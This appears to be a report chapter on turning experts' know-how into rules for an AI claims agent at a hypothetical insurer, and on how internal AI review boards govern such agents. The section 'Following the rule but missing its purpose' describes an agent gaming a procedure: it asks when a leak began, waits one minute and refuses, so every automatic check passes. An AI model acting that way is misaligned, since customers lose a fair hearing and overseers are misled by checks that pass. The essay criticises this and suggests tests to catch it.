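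The psychologist George Kelly introduced the repertory grid in 1955. The interviewer presents three cases and asks how two of them are alike and differ from the third. Suppose the cases are a burst washing-machine hose, a split pipe in a loft, and a shower that leaked behind its tiles. The adjuster answers that the hose and the pipe each left one tidemark, while the shower left several. "One tidemark or several" becomes a scale on which the adjuster can rate other claims. Further sets of three produce further scales, such as firm or soft wood. Because the scales come from the adjuster's answers, the interviewer does not need to know in advance what matters. The ratings fill a grid of claims against scales. If a burst pipe and a slow leak have the same ratings on every scale, the adjuster must be telling them apart by something not yet named.

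Programmers used such methods to collect the "if … then" rules for the expert systems of the 1980s. Li and Zhao mention the Expertise Transfer System, a 1985 program that used Kelly's psychology to help build these rule sets. Cervera writes that expert systems worked in narrow fields but were brittle and expensive to maintain, and constantly needed experts' time. For instance, a rule that several tidemarks mean a slow leak gives the wrong answer in a house with an old stain, and a program with only that rule cannot detect that anything is unusual.

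Older programs applied their rules exactly as written. A language model might detect a gap in a rule, so an incomplete rule is less dangerous than it was with those programs. But with an AI agent, the insurer has to check whether the agent followed the rule as well as whether the rule was right.

### Telling a burst pipe from a slow leak

The invented insurer's policy covers a burst pipe but not a slow leak. After the interviews, an adjuster and a programmer draft a rule that damage counts as a slow leak if the file shows at least two of three signs: more than one tidemark; mould or rotten wood; and a plumber's statement that water had been escaping for weeks. Otherwise, it counts as a burst pipe.

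To test the draft, two adjusters each judge 200 past claims without seeing the other's answers. They agree on 170. The rule matches their answer on 153 of those 170, or 90 per cent.

| Adjusters' judgement | Claims | Draft rule gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both say burst pipe | 110 | 102 |
| Both say slow leak | 60 | 51 |
| They disagree | 30 | Cannot be scored |

The draft rule matches the adjusters on 90 per cent of the 170 claims. This is a real improvement on treating every leak as a burst pipe, which would match them on 110 claims, or 65 per cent. In eight of the 17 mismatches, the rule would refuse a customer whom both adjusters would pay, and in the other nine it would pay for a slow leak. The insurer should count these two kinds of error separately, because a revision could raise the total score and still refuse more valid claims.

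The other 30 claims have no score because nobody has established the right answers. On each one, the rule's result matches one adjuster and contradicts the other. Counting all 30 as mistakes would give 153 out of 200, or 76.5 per cent, and counting them all as correct would give 91.5 per cent. Leaving them out gives 90 per cent, but that figure covers only claims clear enough for two adjusters to agree on, and the agent will also receive unclear ones.

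Somebody therefore has to decide the 30 claims, and how depends on why the adjusters disagreed. Suppose the claims manager goes through them with both adjusters. In six claims, one adjuster had overlooked something in the file and now agrees with the other. In 12, they see the same facts but read the policy differently, because one thinks "weeks" means two and the other six. More evidence will not settle that, so the manager has to decide what the insurer means by the word, probably with a lawyer's advice, and the decision then binds the adjusters as well as the agent. In the last 12, the photographs are too blurred for anyone to tell. The right result for these is to ask for more evidence or send the claim to an adjuster, which the draft rule does not allow for.

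If the rule matches the manager's decision on nine of the 18 claims now settled, its score falls to 162 out of 188, or 86 per cent, which is a better estimate of how it will perform. Giving a third adjuster the casting vote would have been quicker, but a two-to-one vote on the meaning of "weeks" might go the other way with different adjusters, and the manager would not have learned that the policy was unclear.

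The mismatches show where to revise. Perhaps five of the eight wrongly refused customers live in old houses where a leak repaired long ago left both tidemarks and mould. The team could change the rule to count only marks that are still damp. The revised rule will do better on these 200 claims because the team wrote it to fit them, so it needs a new test on, say, 100 claims that nobody used in the drafting. Otherwise the team could add an exception for every mistake until the score reached 100 per cent, and still not know how the rule would handle next month's claims.

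Even when both adjusters agree on an answer, the answer does not show how they reached it. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) examined this problem in a study of AI tools in a hospital. As Li and Zhao summarise it, several tools had strong accuracy scores but did not meet the hospital's expectations, and managers had to confront the gap between experts' "know-what" and their richer know-how. At the insurer, the label "slow leak" is know-what, and it does not record that the adjuster telephoned the plumber before deciding. An agent can match the label on an old claim and still fail to make such a call when a new claim needs one, so the adjusters should also write down what they did to reach each answer.

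### Learning from a rule's failures

Li and Zhao's August 2026 paper describes a method for turning failures into better rules. They argue that when an AI system fails when applying an organisation's rules, the fault often lies partly in what the organisation wrote down. They distinguish four gaps. In a boundary gap, the organisation has no record of cases where following the rule went wrong. In a runtime-value gap, staff know which fact matters but do not know it for the present case. In a responsibility gap, nobody has decided who must find out that fact. In a learning gap, the organisation adds another prohibition after each failure and never asks whether its rules leave out something important.

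The method compares a case where a rule worked with a real case where it failed. The team looks for the smallest difference that explains the change in outcome and turns it into a question to ask before acting. For example, the rule that several tidemarks mean a slow leak held behind the shower but failed in the old house. The difference is whether the current leak made the marks, so the question is whether they are still damp.

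The description of when the rule fails has to add information. "The rule does not apply when there is only one tidemark" just restates the rule. Once the team knows the question is whether the marks are damp, it can also replace a vague instruction to send complex claims to a person. The agent should instead send a claim to an adjuster when it cannot answer that question, and a reviewer can check whether it did.

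Li and Zhao also offer a way to judge when to stop looking for new questions. If *T* claims in a row raise no new questions, then with 95 per cent confidence the chance that the next claim will raise one is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*T*), or roughly 3 divided by *T*. After 100 such claims, the limit is about 3 per cent. If the insurer receives 100 leak claims a day, up to about three a day could still raise a new question. The formula assumes that the claims are independent and that their mix stays the same, so it would be unreliable if a hard frost burst hundreds of pipes.

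The paper is conceptual and has no sample or performance measurements. Li and Zhao propose testing ordinary rules against rules that include failures and questions, but have not yet done so. They acknowledge that real failures may have several causes and that analysts may disagree about which difference matters. Several parts of the method are old, including Kelly's use of contrasts. The method's most useful part for the insurer is probably the question used to decide when a claim goes to a person, because it is easy to write and check.

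### Having a model write the rules

Interviews depend on what experts can put into words. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried giving a language model records of experts' behaviour and asking it to write down their reasoning as steps. This method produces a text that people can read and compare with an agent's work, whereas the customer-support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied passed on good workers' habits without stating them.

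Each record was a real online conversation in which a primary-school pupil makes a mistake in mathematics, with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and turned their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which wrote its own guide. For comparison, the model also wrote a guide without seeing any conversations.

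GPT-4o then replied to 122 new mistakes using each guide. Its replies scored about 0.25 points higher with the guide drawn from conversations than with the interview guide, on a 10-point scale that averaged usefulness, care and how human the reply sounded. In a second experiment, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics wrote replies themselves, which were scored only for usefulness and care. Without a guide, they scored 0.84 points below the experts. With the interview guide they scored 0.43 points below, and with the guide from conversations they roughly matched the experts.

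The improvement was mostly in tone. Neither experiment found a statistically significant difference in usefulness between the guide based on interviews and the guide based on conversations. The conversation-based guide told tutors early on to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and about 60 per cent of the novices' replies began with something like "Great job". A language model also did the scoring. When eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies, their overall ratings correlated fairly well with the model's (0.71), but their usefulness ratings correlated less well (0.54). General tutoring tips from the web scored about as well overall as the conversation-based guide, though lower on usefulness. Nobody measured whether any child learned more.

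The study is therefore good evidence that a model can find habits in experts' work that interviews had not emphasised, but weaker evidence that these habits matter most. The method also needs a capable model. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the guides were no better than no guide, but the main results largely held with newer Claude models.

The insurer could have a model draft rules from its past leak claims in the same way. If the adjusters had been refusing claims with blurred photographs, that habit might appear in the draft, where somebody could see it and remove it. But the draft may describe the adjusters' behaviour wrongly, so the insurer needs to test it on past claims, just as it would test rules written by hand.

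### Why workers withhold what they know

Workers may not agree to such use of their expertise. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the simulated tasks called for judgement, such as human resources staff handling a private complaint about a manager, or sales staff negotiating a discount larger than they could approve. Participants could correct what a language model had extracted from their work before deciding whether to release anything to an organisation's shared collection. Of the 30 participants randomly assigned to share with AI systems, 23 (77 per cent) agreed to let the systems use their material, compared with 30 of the 31 (97 per cent) assigned to share with human professionals.

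Participants then rated possible consequences from 1 to 7. Those sharing with AI expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them (4.1 against 3.1) and more control over how others would interpret what they knew (4.7 against 3.9). In written answers, five of them mentioned fear of being replaced, as did one in the other group. One participant wanted a promise that the system would not "take my info & thoughts and replace me". Participants sharing with people mentioned helping others about twice as often.

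People seemed likely to be more willing to contribute if they received credit for later use and could correct, restrict or withdraw their contributions. Both conditions appealed more to the AI group. Some participants preferred to stay anonymous, however, so an employer should not assume that everyone wants their name on a rule.

The sample was so small that the difference between the groups would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard if one fewer person had refused to share with AI. The researchers described the AI systems only broadly, so it is unclear which features put people off. Participants earned $10 for an hour's simulated work, and all could refuse, which employees often cannot. Song and colleagues cite a field experiment by Cullen, Li and Li (2026) on how career incentives affect the knowledge that workers supply for training AI. An adjuster's hope of promotion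 for explaining difficult leaks well might outweigh the fear of redundancy.

Workers may also hide their failures, which Li and Zhao's method needs most. The photocopier technicians in Orr's study told their stories to colleagues, but a dated record of who misjudged a ceiling may reappear in that person's appraisal, so staff may leave the mistake out or tidy it up. The insurer might then see 100 consecutive claims without a new question and conclude that its rule was complete, when the adjusters had only stopped reporting problems. Li and Zhao suggest considering whether to keep records for learning separate from disciplinary records, and whether the reusable rule needs a name attached. The insurer could do both for ordinary mistakes, but it cannot promise that staff will never have to answer for serious ones.

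An AI interviewer would not remove these motives. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built one that questions employees in turn and pieces together what each knows about a company's data. It recovered all the relevant knowledge in 94.9 per cent of 864 trials. However, language models played the employees, so the trials did not test whether people who fear losing their jobs would share what they know.

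### Skill files

The insurer still has to give the agent the finished rules. A skill file contains written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The agent typically starts with only a short description of each skill and loads the full text when it needs it. The shortened handbook that the software team gave the claims agent served much the same purpose. It left out the sentence about weeks, which is a typical fault.

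*Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a procedure that requires a manager's approval for expenses above $250. A programmer has to tell the agent whether an expense of exactly $250 counts and where to find the manager's address. If these answers go only into the skill file, they may disappear when the company raises the limit to $300 and a model regenerates the file. Over time, the written procedure and the agent's instructions stop matching.

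Their remedy is to put business rules and exceptions into the procedure that people read, and technical details into a separate document that is kept through revisions. In an early test on three procedures, for expenses, hiring and copy-editing, adding the missing rules and exceptions made the procedures between two and three and a half times as long. This suggests that readers have to work out much of what a short procedure omits.

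In a later test on eight procedures, a model generated skill files from the two documents, and a model with a different prompt judged whether they worked the same way as files a person had corrected. The share that passed rose from 12 to 58 per cent, but largely because the judging model received more information about which differences mattered. Without one of the reports it received, the share was 29 per cent. The test is better evidence that skill files are hard to compare than that the method solves the problem.

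*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026), written by a Yahoo employee, describes a collection of 87 skill files at the company. The 67 engineers who answered a survey estimated that the collection saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. Other evidence is mixed. Bakal cites one study in which instruction files in software projects cut agents' running time by 28 per cent, and another in which they lowered the share of tasks that agents completed and raised costs by more than 20 per cent. A longer file is therefore not necessarily better, and the insurer should compare the agent's results with and without each addition.

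The Yahoo design includes validators, which are scripts inside a skill that automatically test the work against the company's standards. At the insurer, a validator could block any refusal of a leak claim if the file lacks a plumber's statement about how long the leak lasted, but it could not check whether the statement was true.

### How well agents follow written procedures

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built by researchers at Amazon to measure whether agents can carry out standard operating procedures, the step-by-step instructions that companies write for routine work. The first version of the paper reported average success rates of 27 per cent for one type of agent and 48 per cent for ReAct agents, which alternate between written reasoning and actions.

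Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026) had experts write procedures for the current version of their benchmark in 12 fields, such as patient registration, dangerous goods and customer service. A model then produced the software tools and test data, and experts checked them. An agent receives a procedure and a case, calls the tools and has to reach the recorded result. Some of the 2,411 tasks include irrelevant details or tools that look suitable but aren't. One procedure for video annotation comes with 26 tools. Another, for detecting abuse of referral rewards, has a simple version with three possible outcomes and a harder one with seven.

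On this version, Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4 per cent of tasks as a ReAct agent, while the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 63.3 per cent. The best result varied by field, from 57 to 100 per cent. An organisation that upgrades its model should therefore retest its own procedures.

Wizwand's results page *Instruction-following and procedural reasoning on SOP-Bench* lists five much higher scores from April 2026, between 85 and 100 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every task right in two agent systems and 85 per cent in a third, so the surrounding software affected the score even with the same model. All five scores are multiples of five, which suggests a small sample of tasks, and they may not be comparable with results on the full benchmark.

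*SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a related benchmark that uses complicated business procedures. According to Nakayama and colleagues, it revealed three recurring kinds of failure: "route blindness", fragility in conversation, and calculation mistakes when the context is complex. Calculation mistakes are the easiest of these to check for, because ordinary software can repeat the calculation.

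High scores on such tests show that an agent can follow a good procedure, not that an organisation has one. Experts made sure that the logic of each case in SOP-Bench was unambiguous, so it contains nothing like the 30 claims on which the adjusters disagreed. The benchmark also defines the right answer as whatever follows from the procedure, so an agent with a perfect score would still refuse the ceiling claim if its instructions lacked the sentence about weeks.

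### Following the rule but missing its purpose

An agent can also obey a good rule in a way that defeats its purpose. Suppose the insurer's procedure requires the agent, before refusing a claim, to ask the customer when the leak began. The agent sends the question, waits one minute and sends the refusal. The log shows the question before the refusal, so every automatic check passes, but the customer has had no real chance to answer.

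An employee could do the same, but most would realise that the question was meant to catch mistakes. The agent may not have that information, or a target for fast settlement may lead it to ignore the question's purpose. The novice tutors' "Great job" carries a similar risk. Praise is easy to add and check for, but a tutor can begin every reply with it without helping a pupil find the mistake.

A more exact rule, such as a wait of seven days, would fix how long the agent waits, but the agent could still put the question in words that few customers understand. The insurer can also write the purpose next to the rule, and test the agent on invented claims where the two conflict. It can separately measure whether the purpose is being met by counting how often a customer's answer changes the decision. If 300 answers in a month change no decisions, either the agent's first decisions were all correct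 or it is ignoring the answers. An adjuster who reads 20 of the answers should be able to tell which.

A written purpose gives the agent room for interpretation and makes a breach harder to prove. The insurer can limit that room by restricting what the agent may do when following a rule seems to defeat the rule's purpose. The agent may then send the claim to an adjuster, but it may not refuse a claim that is payable under the rule.

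## Internal review boards

A review board is an internal committee that examines proposed uses of AI and either advises on them or decides whether they go ahead. At the hypothetical insurer, the claims department wrote and tested the rule for telling a burst pipe from a slow leak, and would also save the most work if the agent used it. Someone without that interest should review the plan before it affects customers.

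An internal review board is different from a company's board of directors, which oversees the whole business. A&O Shearman's *The Board’s Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) describes the directors' role as fitting AI governance to the company's strategy, resources and appetite for risk. The insurer's directors might decide whether agents may refuse claims at all, but they would not study a test on 100 leaks.

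A research ethics board, which Americans call an institutional review board, protects people who take part in research. It seldom deals with a company's everyday business, and data projects are often exempt from its review. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 practitioners for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, and none considered such a board sufficient for AI. One objection was that it is not designed to monitor a system for long after approval.

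Members of an outside advisory panel do not work for the company, so they can criticise it without risking their jobs. However, they depend on the company to tell them what it is planning.

### One proposal, step by step

Suppose that after the ceiling claim the insurer blocked its agent from refusing any leak claim, and adjusters have made those decisions since. In December 2026 the claims manager asks the review board to let the agent refuse claims for slow leaks under the revised rule.

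The process starts with a short intake form, on which the claims manager states what the agent will do, whom it affects, what the worst likely mistake is and how someone would put it right. In the first version, the manager gives the purpose as "faster handling of leaks". The board's secretary sends the form back because nobody could tell from those words that the agent will turn customers down.

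The secretary then assigns a risk tier. Staff can approve a low-risk proposal in a few days, two board members examine a medium-risk one, and the full board meets to review a high-risk one. A wrong refusal costs a customer money, and many customers will not complain, so this proposal goes to the full board. The claims manager doesn't choose the tier, because a proposer short of time would tend to pick the lowest.

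A week before the meeting, the members receive the rule, the agent's entry in the register and the test results. In the new test on 100 leak claims, the revised rule would have refused two customers whom both adjusters would have paid. The insurer receives about 100 leak claims a day, so the rule would probably wrongly refuse about two customers a day, but because the test was so small, the true figure could plausibly be as high as seven.

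At the meeting, a lawyer asks what happens if the plumber's report doesn't say how long the leak lasted. The claims manager answers that the agent will pass the claim to an adjuster. An adjuster from the motor insurance department asks how the agent handled blurred photographs. The team had left claims with such photographs out of the test because nobody could judge them, but they are among the claims the agent is most likely to get wrong. The board postpones its decision for a week so that the team can run 30 of these claims and confirm that the agent refers every one to an adjuster.

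The board then approves the proposal with conditions:

- The agent may refuse at most 20 leak claims a day.
- An adjuster rereads each refusal by the end of the next working day.
- Every refusal letter explains how to have a person look at the claim again.
- The claims manager stops the leak refusals if adjusters overturn more than 14 in a week.

The last figure comes from the test. Two wrong refusals among roughly 40 leak refusals a day is one in 20, so an agent limited to 20 leak refusals a day should make about one wrong refusal a day, or seven a week. Twice that number would suggest the test had missed something.

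The permission lapses on 1 February 2027, as does the agent's other authority, but only the board can renew the permission. The claims manager remains the agent's owner throughout.

### What each design choice trades away

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company faces when it creates such a board. The paper is written for companies that develop advanced AI and focuses mainly on harm to large numbers of people. Some of its options would therefore be excessive for an insurer that buys its model, but most of the trade-offs are the same.

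A company first has to decide whether its board gives advice or has a veto. Schuett and colleagues expect boards with binding powers to reduce risk more, but they also expect many companies to resist creating them. They add that an internal board's decisions can hardly be legally binding, because the company controls the board and can dissolve it. A veto at the insurer would therefore last only as long as the directors upheld it. It would also take a decision away from the claims manager, who might later blame the board for a bad result. Advice avoids this problem, but a manager in a hurry can ignore it. The insurer could compromise by letting the operations director overrule the board in writing, with a copy to the directors. Duke University (2024) studied governance in health systems and found that the final decision may rest with top executives or with the managers who buy the tool. It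 concluded that, in either case, the decision-makers have to take the board's recommendations seriously.

The ethics boards that Schuett and colleagues list had between 7 and 22 members. A larger board can examine more cases and draw on more kinds of expertise, while a smaller one reaches agreement more easily but suffers more if one member has a conflict of interest. Senior members can more easily get information and influence managers, but they are harder to recruit, and junior staff often do the actual work. Inviting specialists without making them full members can keep the core group manageable. Michigan Medicine, a university hospital system, publishes a committee charter that lists members by department and, separately, "consulting guests" from offices such as compliance and patient experience.

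Whoever appoints the members can influence the board's decisions for years. Google closed an outside AI council in 2019, one week after announcing it, following protests against some of its chosen members. Schuett and colleagues suggest that in many cases a separate committee should choose the first members, and that the board will be more independent if it then chooses their successors. However, such a board may keep choosing people who think alike. Schuett and colleagues also recommend that nobody should be able to remove a member for how they decided a case.

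The reporting line matters most when the review board's advice is unwelcome. If the insurer's review board reports to the operations director, whose budget benefits from the claims agent, the director may not pass on a critical finding. Schuett and colleagues prefer a direct channel to the board of directors, ideally to its risk committee. However, managers may become more guarded with a review board that can report them to the directors, and an internal review board relies on managers for much of its information.

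A board with a wide scope leaves fewer uses of AI unexamined, but more of them have to wait for review. Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital network in New Jersey, puts every use of AI through a structured review, whether its own staff or a vendor developed it. The insurer could limit its board to agents that affect customers or move money, but the board would then miss an agent that ranks job applicants unless whoever wrote the scope had thought to include recruitment.

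Publishing a board's decisions puts pressure on the company to follow them, and Schuett and colleagues list the threat of a public outcry as one of the few ways an advisory board can influence a company. But the insurer's proposals describe how it detects fraud, and staff may be less frank about weaknesses if customers and competitors will read the file. A short summary for all employees would keep most of the detail private and still show the next team what the board expects.

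Schuett and colleagues warn that a board will be biased towards inaction if its decisions need too many votes or too many members present. Inaction is the cautious outcome for a new agent, because the agent stays off, but it lets an agent that is already running carry on. The permission for leak refusals should therefore lapse automatically.

Some see an ethics board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates other checks. It can also weaken those checks. If an insurer's risk staff assume that the board will catch a poor test, they may read the test less carefully, while the board assumes that they have already read it.

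### Axon's ethics board

The best-documented failure is that of the AI ethics board at Axon, an American company that makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras. The board was an outside panel of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. It could only advise, but for several years Axon often took its advice. In their resignation letter, Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members credited the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media.

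In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, and specified the controls that a responsible trial would need. On 2 June, nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far larger plan to place such drones in schools and public places, linked to constant camera surveillance. The board had never considered that use. Its members had pleaded with the company to wait, and nine of them resigned on 6 June. (Schuett and colleagues give the board 11 members, but an 8–4 vote requires 12, the number in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).)

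Axon paused the programme after the resignations, so the members had some power, but they could use it only once. Three months later the company introduced a new advisory council, led by an Axon executive vice president. The Markup found that the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website and that the new council had published none there. Axon described the council as independent. The company also continued to explore armed drones, arguing that they could save lives by replacing guns. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun a trial of Axon's facial recognition, which the company had given up in 2019 because of its board. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, called the trial early field research, not a product launch.

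A veto would not have let the board stop Axon's plan for schools, because Axon never submitted the plan to it. A rule that nothing goes ahead without review would have helped more, provided that somebody above the chief executive had enforced it. Employees on an internal review board are in a weaker position than Axon's advisers were, because those who resign in protest also lose their salaries.

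### What 17 interviews found

Hadley and colleagues provide a rare account of how internal boards operate. Between July and September 2023 they interviewed 17 people, mostly in technical roles, at companies, public bodies, universities and non-profit organisations. Eight interviewees described a board or similar committee that reviewed algorithms.

| Sector | Who decides | How the board measures success |
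|---|---|---|
| Government | Others; the board has no decision power | Not specified |
| Technology | Others; the board has no decision power | Not yet determined |
| Health | The board, by majority vote | Approvals, and problems caught before deployment |
| Health | The board, by unanimous vote | Not yet determined |
| Health | The board's co-chairs | Tools registered, reviews and their outcomes |
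| Health | Others; the board has no decision power | Not specified |
| Finance | The board, by consensus | Overdue findings that still need resolving |
| Finance | The board, by consensus | No public failures |

Some boards examined every algorithm, while others read only the documentation or waited for developers to ask. Five relied on volunteers, one of whom said it was hard to get timely work from people with other jobs to do. In finance, low-risk approvals could be almost instant, and complex ones took two weeks to a month. One person in health care described a process that took more than a year for tools that work with patients' electronic records.

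Four interviewees worked where a single executive could approve algorithms. They valued the speed and clear responsibility, but interviewees worried about conflicts of interest, gaps in one person's knowledge and what would happen when that person left.

Nearly everyone found it difficult to measure success. Most of the measures in the table are counts, and nobody could say what number would mean success. The number of reviews shows that a board is busy. The number of problems caught is more useful, but it can fall because proposals have improved or because the board has become careless. An absence of public failures may be due to luck. The insurer could get a better measure by putting some claims tools through two separate reviews and checking whether both groups of reviewers find the same problems.

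One board that decides by unanimous vote is enough to prove that an organisation can work that way, but a sample this small cannot show how common boards are. Eight out of 17 is 47 per cent. Even if Hadley and colleagues had drawn the 17 at random, the true share could have been anywhere from about 23 to 72 per cent. In fact, they looked for people likely to be involved in responsible AI, some of them at a conference on fairness, which probably made boards seem more common than they were. They also did not record organisations' names, so two interviewees might have described the same board.

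Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance. Their evidence is mainly that people use boards and like the idea of them. Of the nine interviewees who did not report having a board, seven liked the idea. The study did not compare the harm done by algorithms at organisations with and without boards, so it is still unclear whether boards reduce that harm.

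### Two hospital groups in 2026

CommonSpirit Health, which runs about 150 hospitals in the United States, sends its proposals to one central committee. *What's Holding AI Back?* (Wicklund, 2025) reported in October 2025 that the committee met every two weeks and included ethicists, nurses, lawyers and security staff. Proposals first go through councils for data management and patients, and afterwards to a steering committee of IT executives. The committee had rejected some tools because they did not seem clinically effective, and others because of possible bias or the way a vendor might use data.

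By July 2026 the committee had 25 members and had rejected 17 proposals, according to AHA's *Avoiding Missteps*, an account of an American Hospital Association meeting. CommonSpirit had 260 active AI tools by then. Outsiders cannot calculate the committee's rejection rate from these figures because they don't know the total number of proposals. The 260 tools exclude any that the committee approved and CommonSpirit later retired, and may include some that are older than the committee. The figures also leave out proposals that teams withdrew or that are still awaiting a decision.

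In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI at CommonSpirit*, chief information officer Daniel Barchi says the committee's 17 refusals prove the system works. They do prove that the committee can refuse. It turned away a vendor of software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients, for example, because the vendor could not meet its requirements on patient data. But the committee could still have refused some good tools and approved some bad ones. A committee with clear, well-known standards might also refuse very few proposals, because teams would stop submitting hopeless ones.

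Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing committee of its board of directors instead of creating a separate AI committee. Teams drawn from several departments evaluate, approve and carry out projects in their own areas, and aim to decide within 30 days of the first idea. An Intermountain executive told Becker's Hospital Review (*Intermountain turns AI into a tailwind*) that dozens of projects arrive each month and that riskier ones can go up to the board.

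Intermountain's arrangement puts decisions close to people who know the work. It also lets the same team approve a project and carry it out, which weakens the separation of duties that the insurer relies on for payments. CommonSpirit's committee is more detached and can apply one standard everywhere, but its 25 members have to understand everything from billing to cancer screening. Intermountain's 30 days is only a target, and neither group has published error rates that would show which arrangement protects patients better.

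### How a queue grows

The most common complaint about review boards is delay. Elion's *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand* reported in November 2025 that hospitals' AI committees received nearly three submissions for every two decisions they made. Most health systems received four to six proposals a month, but half decided fewer than three. Two-thirds involved at least 15 people in the work, yet more than three-quarters had the equivalent of two or fewer full-time staff to run it.

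Elion interviewed leaders from more than 20 prominent health systems and ran a survey. Its *Build an AI governance program that works* advertises the full report with a set of templates for $695, so Elion has an interest in the result. The ratio is plausible but may not apply to smaller hospitals, let alone insurers.

Suppose six proposals a month reach the invented insurer's board, which decides four. The queue grows by two a month:

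| Months since the start | Proposals waiting | Wait for a new proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 3 months |
| 12 | 24 | 6 months |
| 24 | 48 | 12 months |

If *a* proposals arrive each month and the board decides *d* of them, a proposal submitted after *t* months will wait (*a*/*d* − 1) × *t* months. When the ratio of *a* to *d* is 3 to 2, the wait is half of *t*. The wait depends on this ratio and not on the number of proposals, so it grows as fast for a board that receives 60 a month and decides 40 as for one that receives 3 and decides 2. The formula assumes that both rates stay the same, that the board takes proposals in order and that every team waits for a decision. In practice, some teams will withdraw their proposals, and others will go ahead without permission.

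To clear a backlog, a board must decide proposals faster than new ones arrive. The insurer's board has 24 proposals waiting and receives six more each month. To clear the backlog in six months, it would have to decide ten a month, two and a half times as many as before.

Waiting for review can harm customers. If the claims manager proposes restoring the missing sentence about weeks, the correction might sit in the review queue behind a marketing chatbot for six months while the agent keeps refusing valid claims. The owner should be able to make such a correction at once and have it reviewed afterwards, as with lowering a payment limit.

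Surveys of frustrated managers are weaker evidence of harm, because a useful review will complicate some projects. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* cites a OneTrust survey in which 96 per cent of respondents said that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one project. It would be more useful to know how long review boards spent on proposals they approved without changes, since those delays brought the least benefit.

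### Tiers, patterns and local boards

Risk tiers keep simple proposals away from the full board. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026* reports that University Hospitals in Cleveland was creating several levels of approval so that lower-risk uses could move quickly. Large technology companies can hardly manage without such tiers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in a year, or about 48 a week, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses.

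If half of the insurer's proposals are low-risk and staff can approve them, only three a month reach the board. The board used to decide four a month, two easy and two hard. If a hard proposal takes twice as long as an easy one, the board could decide three hard ones in the same time, which is just enough to stop the queue growing. Staff could approve the easy proposals already in the queue, but the insurer would need extra meetings to clear the 12 hard ones.

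Tiers also give teams a reason to describe their proposals as harmless. The board could fully review a random 10% of low-risk approvals. If several belong in a higher tier, the intake form probably contains the wrong questions.

A pre-approved pattern goes further by approving a whole class of uses in advance. The insurer might allow any agent that reads internal documents and drafts text for an employee, if it cannot send messages, change records or see medical information. A team whose agent meets those terms only has to enter it in the register. According to IT Brief UK, Microsoft's revised internal standard similarly combines requirements for all cases with more specific rules for particular scenarios. But a mistake in a pattern affects every agent that uses it. If the insurer forgot that internal documents include staff disciplinary files, 50 agents might be able to read them.

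Local boards divide the work by subject. At Baptist Health, according to slides by the Advisory Board (2025), leaders for areas such as pharmacy, finance and human resources connect their departments with a central AI oversight committee. At the insurer, a claims board with two experienced adjusters would have asked about blurred photographs sooner than a general committee. But the claims board might also approve an agent that the fraud department's board would refuse. The central board could review high-risk proposals itself, hear appeals and compare a few decisions from each local board every quarter.

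### When management or staff get around the board

Management captures a review board when the board starts to serve the people it should be checking. This can happen without anyone giving an improper order, because the members work with the proposers, depend on the same bonuses and know which projects the chief executive likes. Schuett and colleagues warn that members of an internal board have little protection if they recommend something unpopular, and that they find it harder to talk openly about risks that conflict with profit. Thirteen of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed described tension between responsible AI and profit, and some feared that governance jobs would be among the first to go in a downturn.

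Fixed terms, direct access to the directors and a written record of dissent make a review board harder to capture. The insurer could also ask a former board member to reread a few approvals each year, since that person has nothing to lose by criticising them. These measures help little if the directors themselves want the agent regardless of the risks.

Staff can get around a board by calling a full launch a pilot, dividing one large proposal into several small ones, or switching on an AI feature in software the insurer already owns. Akira Bell, the chief information officer of the research company Mathematica, said that such workarounds "were the things that kept me up at night". TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* reports that Bell's team stopped using the word "governance" because employees saw it as an obstacle, and redesigned the framework to help people work within it.

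Staff are more likely to use a review process that gives them a quick answer and some help, for instance with designing a test. Giving the process a friendlier name will not shorten a six-month wait. The insurer can also make the board harder to bypass by having the software team issue login keys only to agents with an approval number. An unapproved agent could still draft letters on somebody's laptop, but it could not reach the payment system. Punishing everyone who has already bypassed the board would probably lead staff to hide the remaining unapproved agents more carefully, so an amnesty of a month or two might reveal more of them.

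### Approving a proposal that later changes

A board approves a system based on how a team describes its use at the time. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, points out that this use can then change without triggering a new review. Staff may start ranking documents with a tool meant to summarise them, or defer to a tool's recommendations so regularly that it is in effect making the decisions. In both cases, the paperwork still accurately describes the system that the board approved, but not how the organisation now uses it.

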